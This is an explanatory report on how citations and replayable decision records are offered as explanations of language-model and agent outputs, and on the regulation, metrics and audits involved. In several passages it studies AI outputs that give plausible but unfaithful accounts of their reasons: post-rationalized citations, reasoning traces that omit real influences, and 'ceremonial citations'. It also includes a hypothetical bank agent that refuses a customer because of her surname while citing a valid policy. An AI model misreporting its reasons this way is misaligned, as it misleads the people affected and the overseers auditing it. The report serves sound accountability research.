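# Citation grounding and decision replay as explanations of language-model outputs

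## What it means to explain a language model's output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Explaining one of its outputs means saying why the model produced that text and not some other. Organisations that use these models for decisions about money or people often have to give someone such an explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, reports that financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models behind critical activities. Developers tend to offer a citation, in which the output names the document that supports it, and a record of the decision, which an auditor can read or rerun. Whether either of these explains the output depends on how the model produces text and on what one takes "explain" to mean.

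### From input to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how a model generates text. The software splits the input into tokens and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction in a geometric space where related concepts align. The model processes all the tokens together, so that context can shape the result, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the response is complete.

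The processing happens in layers. Each layer takes the vectors from the layer below, does arithmetic on them with numbers that training has fixed (the model's weights), and hands new vectors to the layer above. From the last layer the model computes one score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

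*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a toy example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. So the next word is usually "cat", but about one time in ten it is "car".

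A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying the formula. A low temperature makes the likely tokens more likely and the rest less likely, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. At zero, by convention, the software takes the token with the highest score. Random sampling is one reason the same input can produce different outputs, though small numerical differences between runs can also matter.

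The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If a model writes its decision first and its reasons afterwards, the decision is therefore part of the input when the model generates the reasons. The model generates them with the same next-token procedure as the rest of the answer, and that procedure has no separate step in which the program examines its own computation and reports on it.

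### Retrieval, tools and the record

A language model works from its weights and its input text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a collection, and the software adds them to the input along with the question. Citation grounding ties statements in the output to named source passages. Developers can instruct the model to cite the passages while it answers, in which case it generates the citations as it does the rest of its text. They can also let the model answer first and have a separate search attach sources afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a source attached afterwards cannot reflect how the model reached its answer, because the model had already finished.

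Many systems also give the model tools, such as a database query or a web search. The model generates text that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software, called the harness, runs the tool. In Anthropic's coding agent, for example, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it (de Macedo, 2026, *What makes a harness a harness*). *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the working cycle. The harness assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and checks whether the output is a final answer or a request for a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. When the conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it. An agent is a model in a harness with tools.

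The harness usually also writes the record, which consists of the stored inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings of one run. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, uses separate notation for the run and the record. The execution τ is a sequence of steps, each with a tool name, its arguments and the result it returned. The record is R = C(τ), where C represents what the recorder captures. If C keeps only the tool names, a later reader can't tell from the record which customer the agent looked up. A harness typically sits outside the model, so even a detailed record contains the model's input and output text but not the arithmetic in the layers between.

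### A bank's alert

An invented example, similar to Khatchadourian's synthetic compliance tasks, shows how the parts fit together. A bank uses an agent to review alerts about suspicious transactions. One alert is for a customer who made three cash deposits of $9,500 in one week. The model requests a search of the bank's policies, and the harness returns section 4.2, which requires staff to escalate when a customer makes three or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 within seven days. The model then requests the customer's profile, which shows a florist who opened the account two months ago. The final output is "escalate", with a citation to section 4.2. The record contains the alert, both requests, both results, the final output and the model's settings.

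A compliance officer who opens this file finds a decision, a rule that fits it, and a history that looks complete. The officer might naturally conclude that the file explains the decision.

### Two words that authors use differently

Researchers call what the officer wants either explainability or interpretability, but they don't agree on how the two differ. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ties explainability to a system's mechanisms, or "how" it made a decision, and interpretability to "why" it made the decision and what the output means to the user. IBM roughly reverses these meanings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe it as using interpretability for a model's inner workings and explainability for the reasons for its output. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same pattern as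 IBM. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and academics, 7 of whom were willing to treat the words as interchangeable.

Regulators also disagree about what explainability means. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which concerns the system itself. The OECD's principles emphasise whether people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) notes the field's "terminological inconsistency" and adopts explainability as the umbrella term, defined as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Under this definition, an explanation must be comprehensible to its audience and give the system's actual reasons, but it can do the first without the second.

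### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) centers on the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers repeatedly conflated the two, and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

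One of their cases applies easily to the bank. Suppose that engineers train a separate text generator on compliance officers' past justifications and have it write a paragraph for each of the agent's decisions. The paragraphs will read well because the generator learned from well-written ones. But they would read just as well if the agent had in fact reacted to the florist's surname, because the generator's training never rewarded it for being right about the agent.

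Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system that highlights words in the input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful, so better decisions by users do not show that it is faithful. Asking people to rate faithfulness does not work either, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

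"How the model reached its output" has no agreed definition. A printout of every multiplication would be complete but unreadable, and anything short enough to read loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

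### Four questions about one output

The officer's "why did it escalate?" bundles together several questions that call for different evidence:

- Support: does section 4.2 back the answer "escalate" for this alert?
- Dependence: would the answer have been different without section 4.2 in the input?
- Repetition: does the agent give the same answer when it runs again under the same conditions?
- Computation: what did the model's layers do between the input and the word "escalate"?

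Support is a relation between two texts, so it doesn't show how the model reached its output. Section 4.2 would support the decision equally well if a clerk or a coin toss had made it. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A retrieved document states that it is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or training may already have made "Berlin" by far the most likely next token. In the version of the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" is the most likely token after "The capital of Germany is", with "Bonn" a distant second and "Paris" further back. If the answer came from training and the model then attached a document that happened to match, Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The output, including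 the citation, is identical in both cases. They reserve the term citation faithfulness for citations where the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

The bank's agent might likewise answer "escalate" even without section 4.2, because its training text may well have included a great deal about people who split up cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes sources that corroborate an output from training sources that contributed to it, and states that methods for generating citations "do not explain model behavior".

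An answer can also depend on a passage that does not support it. Suppose the search had returned a different section, one that tells staff to *close* alerts on small retail businesses but mentions escalation in every other sentence. The repeated word could lead the model to answer "escalate", even though the section contradicts that answer.

Repeating a decision doesn't show what caused it. If the agent escalates the florist's alert in a hundred runs out of a hundred, the cause might be the policy, the amounts, or the surname every time, since a prejudice can produce the same decision consistently. Khatchadourian therefore measures repeatability and support from the evidence separately. An unstable answer can still depend on the passage. If the agent escalates in six runs out of ten with section 4.2 in the input and in two out of ten without it, the passage makes a difference even though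 one run doesn't reliably predict the next.

Suppose that removing section 4.2 reliably changes the output from "escalate" to "dismiss". This shows that the output depends on the passage, but not how the model uses the passage to compute the output. The layers may have compared the deposits with the range in the rule, or the words "tell staff to escalate" may have raised the score of "escalate" regardless of the amounts. These two computations would give the same output for the florist but different outputs for a customer who deposited $200. A complete account of the computation would in principle also settle dependence, since one could work out what the layers would do without the passage. It would not show whether the output is supported. If the bank withdrew section 4.2 last month, the layers could compare the deposits with its range correctly and still be using the wrong rule.

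### Three forms of decision replay

"Replay", like "explainability", has more than one meaning. LangGraph, a software library for building agents, saves checkpoints as an agent runs. LangChain's *Time Travel*, an older page of the library's documentation, describes replaying as a way to revisit and reproduce an agent's past actions. LangChain's newer *Use time travel* describes it as executing the steps after a checkpoint again, with fresh calls to the model that may return different results. Somebody who hears that a decision "can be replayed" cannot tell which meaning is intended, so it helps to have three separate names.

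Playback means reading through a record in order without rerunning the model or any other step. The compliance officer sees the alert come in, then the policy search, then the profile, then the answer. This addresses "what happened", which NIST places under transparency.

In a repeat run, the agent runs the same decision again under stated conditions, and somebody compares the results. Khatchadourian separates a live rerun, where the agent calls its tools afresh, from a controlled one, where the experimenter supplies frozen tool responses. If the florist has since updated her profile, a live rerun may give a new answer for reasons unrelated to the model. Fixing the seed, the number that starts off the software's random choices, is worth doing but doesn't guarantee the same result. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same result, since the agent can reach "escalate" again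 through different lookups.

A changed run executes a recorded decision again with one input or step altered. In LangGraph, continuing from an altered checkpoint is called a fork. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled version, SymTrace, a tool for debugging systems of several cooperating agents. SymTrace records the task, the starting state, the configuration, every result that a model or tool returned, the order of events, and which events depended on which. To test a change, it restarts the system from the beginning and intercepts each call to a model or tool. If the call matches the recorded one, SymTrace returns the stored result; otherwise, it stops. At the chosen point it applies the change, and the models and tools run live from then on.

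In the bank example, a replay could reuse the stored policy search and its result unchanged until the officer replaces section 4.2 with a version that has a higher threshold. Only the steps after that replacement are new. The model computes nothing during the reused steps, so a perfect match there is no evidence that the model would have repeated them. Once the new steps begin, the agent may request something the record does not contain, such as a second policy section, and Khatchadourian notes that a frozen environment needs an explicit rule for such calls.

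In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends storing an altered run as a separate branch that identifies the event it replaces, because the original run remains evidence of what the agent did. Mixing the two can leave the file with a consistent-looking history that never took place.

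## How citations and replay are offered as explanations

The compliance officer's file counts as an explanation under at least one official definition, though not necessarily under others. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The citation to section 4.2 is evidence for the output, and the record is evidence about the process.

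The definition is deliberately broad. The report proposes four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable. The principle called Explanation only requires that some evidence or reasoning comes with the output, whether or not it is correct. Meaningful adds that the intended readers must understand it. A system could satisfy both with a clear and false story about itself, and the principle of Explanation Accuracy is there to rule that out. It requires that the explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. (Knowledge Limits, the remaining principle, is about when a system should decline to answer.)

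Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. The bank's agent could correctly escalate the florist's alert while the file records the wrong cause. It could also apply a withdrawn policy, and the file could accurately record that it did. According to Phillips and colleagues, researchers in 2021 had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

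The report also allows the level of detail to vary, so a short explanation can omit most of the process. For example, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, which is the right choice in an emergency. But an explanation that names the wrong cause would probably not meet the report's standard.

### The FINOS tiers

NIST proposes principles for explanations in general. *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a governance framework from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, is more concrete about records. It sets out four tiers of record-keeping for AI agents, and a firm chooses a tier for each use based on the stakes.

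At Tier 0 the firm keeps almost no records. It documents why and logs basic security events, such as failed logins. This tier is for low-stakes work under human oversight, such as programming where colleagues review the code, and for cases where a leak of stored data would be worse than a missing audit trail.

Tier 1 is the lowest tier at which the firm logs the decision itself. The log contains the prompts, data sources, timestamps, tool calls and final outcome, in enough detail to reproduce a problem in a test environment. The stated aim is to reconstruct "what happened" without having to explain "why it happened". The bank's file is roughly a Tier 1 record with a citation added.

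FINOS recommends Tier 2 for customer-facing decisions and for regulated activities that require an explanation. Tier 2 requires the model to generate its reasoning before each tool call, and the firm to log that text with a plain-language explanation of the decision. For instance, before requesting the florist's profile, the model might write that the deposits fall within the range in section 4.2 and that the account's age is worth checking. Where feasible, the log also includes confidence scores and the alternatives considered. Tier 3, for high-risk transactions and fully autonomous systems, adds more detailed reasoning, complete context, live monitoring and cryptographic protection against tampering.

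The step from "what" to "why" therefore consists mostly of text that the model writes. If the model writes this text before the tool call, it can influence the call, which a justification written afterwards cannot. But the text may still leave out other things that influenced the call.

FINOS does warn firms about one gap, the reasoning tokens that some providers hide. These tokens are the text a model generates before its visible answer. FINOS says that firms using such models (its example is OpenAI's o1) cannot fully reach Tier 3 and should document the limitation. This treats the problem as incomplete capture, but a firm that captured every reasoning token would still have to find out whether the text accurately reflected the model's computation.

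### The claim that replay shows why

Vendors can make stronger claims. *Can We Replay AI Agent Decisions to Understand Why They Happened?* (2026), an article by LoginRadius, which sells identity-management software, says that decision replay "transforms AI from a black box into an explainable system".

The replay procedure in LoginRadius's article is mostly playback. Investigators restore the prompt, the retrieved documents, the reasoning steps, the tool calls, the agent's permissions and the output, and review them in order. In places the article describes something closer to a rerun, where investigators feed the recorded inputs back into the model and watch it work through them. LoginRadius concedes that this won't always reproduce the original outcome. It attributes the differences to changes in external systems and recommends storing snapshots of documents and tool results. Snapshots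 address that problem, but random sampling and small numerical differences between runs can still change the output.

Some of the uses in the article are reasonable. If an agent opened a restricted database, a log of its permissions can show whether it was authorised to, and reading the log requires no theory of the model. To explain why an agent acted, though, the article relies on logged reasoning traces or summaries of them, much as Tier 2 does. Without the traces, the remaining record is close to a Tier 1 record.

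### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for logs and for explanations. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after release, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, but need not contain the reasons for a match.

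FINOS interprets Article 12 more strictly, stating that Tier 3 satisfies it and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. A Tier 1 log might well miss some of the events that monitoring requires, but the wording of Article 12 does not require logs to include model-written reasoning.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. Article 12 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

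### The right to an explanation

*Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, gives people the right to obtain from a deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

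The explanation here has to cover the deployer's decision, which may not be the same as the model's output. If an officer checks the evidence independently before deciding, the officer's reasons are presumably the main elements of the decision. If the officer approves whatever the agent recommends, there may be no reasons apart from the agent's output. The article does not specify how much of the model's workings the explanation must cover in that case.

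Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113* as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. On paper the right already applies, but it is less clear whether many people can use it. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The same amendment also exempts operators from the Act for high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design later changes significantly, and sets a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A bank could argue on either ground that it does not yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. A customer could answer that the legislators changed the other dates but not this one.

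Regardless of these dates, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right it grants. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information she was entitled to, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do.

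According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment of 27 February 2025, the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Simply handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved.

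The case concerned credit scoring, not a language model, but "actually applied" is a demanding standard for anyone who uses a language model. Read literally, it excludes a rationale that is merely consistent with the decision.

A decision can still fall under these rules when a human signs it at the end. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the court held that an automated step can itself be the decision if it plays a determining role, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, explains. How the GDPR and the AI Act fit together is still partly unsettled. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (June 2026) reported that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on it.

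### Which question each demand addresses

| Demand | What it requires | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, Explanation | Some evidence or reasoning with the output | Support |
| NIST, Explanation Accuracy | A correct account of the reason or the process | Dependence, computation |
| FINOS, Tier 1 | Enough data to reconstruct and reproduce a run | Repetition |
| FINOS, Tiers 2 and 3 | Model-written reasoning as well | Computation, by the model's own account |
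| AI Act, Article 12 | Logs of relevant events | None directly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Support, perhaps dependence |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Dependence, computation in outline |

None of these demands is explicitly for citations, though a citation is an easy way to supply "evidence" or the "main elements" of a decision. Tier 1 requires the data needed to reproduce a run, but not a set number of runs or a rate at which they must agree. If the bank's agent escalates the same alert in only six runs out of ten, nothing in the table specifically requires the bank to find that out.

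### What the subject of a decision needs

There is a good argument that the person affected by a decision doesn't need an account of the computation. People who review a clerk's decision look at the stated grounds and the evidence rather than the clerk's brain. Banks generally don't tell customers about money-laundering alerts, so a loan is a better example than the alert. Suppose the bank's agent refuses the florist a loan, citing section 7.1 of the lending policy, which lets staff refuse any business whose account is less than six months old. She could challenge this by showing that she has banked there for four years and only switched accounts in the spring, or that the bank repealed section 7.1. Either would undermine the refusal whatever happened in the model's layers, while a list of vectors would give her nothing to dispute.

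The CJEU partly supports this view, since it tied the explanation to the customer's ability to understand and challenge the decision. So does a proposal by Wachter and colleagues, who consider counterfactual explanations sufficient, according to Phillips and colleagues. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a specified different result. For example, if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. It need not reveal how the system works internally, which also helps a company protect its trade secrets.

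A stated reason can justify a decision without having caused it. Suppose the refusal depended on the florist's surname. Her account is two months old, and section 7.1 does permit refusal, so she checks both, finds nothing to dispute and gives up. Or she waits until the account is old enough, applies again and is refused again. Meanwhile, the agent approves other businesses with new accounts. Every sentence in the bank's letter is true, but because of it she focuses on the wrong issue. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists detecting discrimination among the purposes of the right to an explanation, along with detecting errors and challenging unfair outcomes. BEUC argues that consumers can do none of these without insight into how a system makes its decisions.

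How much this matters depends largely on the rule. Section 7.1 says that staff *may* refuse new accounts, so the stated reason shows only that the bank was allowed to refuse the florist. She still needs to know why it refused her and not the bakery next door. If the section said that staff *must* refuse, the reason would settle her own case, and her remaining complaint would be that the bank makes exceptions for others.

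Counterfactual explanations don't avoid the problem either, because they make claims about the system that can be false. "We would have approved the loan if your account had been six months old" is false if the agent would have refused her anyway. The bank can test this by rerunning the agent with the account age changed, without examining the model's internals. Even a true counterfactual can be selective. If the agent refuses only when the account is new *and* the applicant has that surname, changing either one would reverse the result, and the bank could report only the account. Doing so would make it harder to meet the CJEU's standard, because the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, including her surname.

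## Checking whether the cited source supports the answer

A citation lets the reader check a claim against its source. If the florist doubts the bank's letter, she can compare its claims with section 7.1. To do this on a large scale, researchers split an answer into statements and judge whether the passages cited for each statement support it. The share of statements that are supported is a measure of citation correctness. The scores depend heavily on how researchers split the answer, what they count as support, and who or what does the judging.

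### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a definition of support that later work builds on, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement s is attributable to a set P of source passages if an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes because a listener can work out his age from these dates, even though the paragraph doesn't mention it.

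"He was 25 years old" can't pass the test on its own, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. The test therefore applies to a paraphrase that adds the missing context from the conversation. Annotators first read the output without the source and answered whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and answered whether it fully supported the output. The order matters because annotators who can already see the source tend to use it to make sense of an unclear output. An output failed if even one detail was altered or if missing context made it misleading.

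Reasonable annotators can still disagree about whether a source supports a claim. For example, a source might give running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, and the answer might say that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know already that these three films make up the trilogy. Because of edge cases like this, Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output.

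The test does not check whether P is true and, by design, leaves the quality of the source to other measures. Section 4.2 would pass even if the bank had withdrawn it.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) measures support with two scores. Its benchmark, ALCE, gives a model a question and 100-word passages from Wikipedia or a web crawl, and the model cites passages as it answers. Each sentence of the answer usually counts as one statement. An entailment judge, φ, outputs 1 if a premise entails a hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't.

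Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all of C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it:

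c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Suppose the bank's agent writes a four-sentence answer about the florist and can cite three documents: the alert, section 4.2 and her customer profile.

| Statement | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer made three cash deposits of $9,500 in one week. | Alert | 1 | Alert 1 |
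| Bank policy requires staff to escalate this alert. | Alert, section 4.2, profile | 1 | Alert 1, section 4.2 1, profile 0 |
| The customer opened her account two months ago. | None | 0 | None |
| Florists rarely take in this much cash. | Profile | 0 | Profile 0 |

Citation recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and citation precision is 3/5, or 0.6. In the second row, the statement needs both the alert, for the deposits, and section 4.2, for the rule. Together they support it, so the profile adds nothing. The third statement is true and the profile would support it, but it scores 0 because the answer doesn't cite the profile there. The fourth might also be true, but the profile contains nothing about how much cash florists usually handle.

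When sources overlap, the precision rule can count partly supporting citations as irrelevant. Suppose the second statement also cited a staff handbook that repeats section 4.2's rule. Neither the handbook nor section 4.2 supports the statement without the alert, and the answer could drop either one without losing support. Both would therefore count as irrelevant, although a person would say that each partly supports the statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method overlooks partial support.

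A system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result word for word and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness.

### How automatic judges work and where they go wrong

Early checks relied on people. In 2023, for instance, Liu and colleagues had annotators examine the citations of commercial generative search engines. Human judging is expensive and hard to reproduce, so ALCE uses as φ a model called TRUE, trained on pairs of texts labeled for whether the first entails the second. In more recent studies, researchers often give a general-purpose language model the claim and the source and ask whether the source supports the claim.

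Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can flatter it. If 95% of citations are good, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE's judgments with people's labels and measured a κ of 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision, on a scale where perfect agreement gives 1 and a judge that approves everything gets 0. TRUE's judgments matched the labels 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision.

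Some newer judges do better. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-augmented models, reports agreement between the judge and the majority vote of three people at κ between 0.788 and 0.879. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which covers clinical claims backed by verbatim quotes, a judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of 70 pairs and with another on 88.6%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%, so the judge had little room to improve. But in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with the judge only 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Agreement rose to 75% when the study excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

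A judge's errors matter most when they lean in one direction. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five judges on the same outputs from agents that summarise scientific literature. The judges' figures for the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The researchers had first tested the judges on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages from the SciFact dataset. The most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims and caught 54% of the unsupported ones, while the strictest accepted only 25% of the supported claims and caught 97% of the unsupported ones.

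Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the difference between 3% and 18% comes from strict judges rejecting good citations. That is probably right, but we can't determine how much from the SciFact figures. A judge that accepts only a quarter of supported claims would flag at least three quarters of any set of citations, yet the strictest judge flagged fewer than a fifth of the agents' citations. Its error rate must have been very different on the two kinds of text, so validating a judge on one dataset is weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

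The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, a second judge accepted 60 to 80% of the citations that the first had flagged. An average over thousands of citations may still be reliable, but two validated judges can give opposite answers about whether a particular citation is sound.

Their remedy is to calibrate the judge on human labels. Suppose people have labelled n citations as unsupported, and the judge has given each a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, one sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position k:

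k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90, and the software flags any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds on average, provided that new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. In a test where they didn't, a threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations caught 37%. The threshold had been set using easy cases, where the cited passage was a distractor from elsewhere in the same research paper. The test used harder cases, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the specific claim, as often happens with real unsupported citations.

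### Invented sources, unsupportive sources and wrong sources

A cited source may not exist. Journalists who contributed to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found plausible links to nonexistent pages in answers from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Some of the links pointed to the journalists' own news sites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed an article. Software can look for invented sources by requesting each address, but a request may also fail because a page has moved or the site blocks automated visitors. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats invented sources as a separate problem from whether a source supports the answer, and notes that existing benchmarks for research agents had measured only support.

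Much more often, the source is real but doesn't support the claim. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives examples from the summaries that Google generates above its search results. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the cited pages mentioned. Another described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A single count of unsupported claims doesn't distinguish the first claim, which lacks evidence, from the second, which a cited page contradicts.

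An unreliable source can also support a false or misleading claim. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a satirical column and stated that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostile reactions, without indicating that this was a joke. An entailment judge might well approve the answer, since the column did make that point. Goo and colleagues compared support with truth on PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about the conclusions of medical studies. Over 843 items, their judge's verdicts on support had a κ of 0.02 with the correct conclusions, which is close to chance agreement. They included the test to show that their judge did not detect whether claims were true.

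In law, a statute may also be real and accurately quoted but not govern the case. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, therefore scores existence, fidelity and applicability separately. Agreement between its automatic judge and an expert across these labels was κ = 0.82.

### Audits of search tools and news assistants

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from an exact excerpt, and Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and gave them to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Gemini, for 1,600 queries in all. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search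 would trace to the original within the first three results. The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer, and some made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct citations. Each query had a clear right answer, so the test avoided disputes about what counts as support, but the task was unlike most of what people ask these tools.

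The EBU study is closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions about the news, and evaluated 2,709 responses. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the responses and a significant problem of any kind in 45%. Gemini accounted for many of the significant sourcing problems. It had them in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link to a specific source in 42% of its responses. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the assistants' references as "ceremonial citations", which look like research but don't support the claims.

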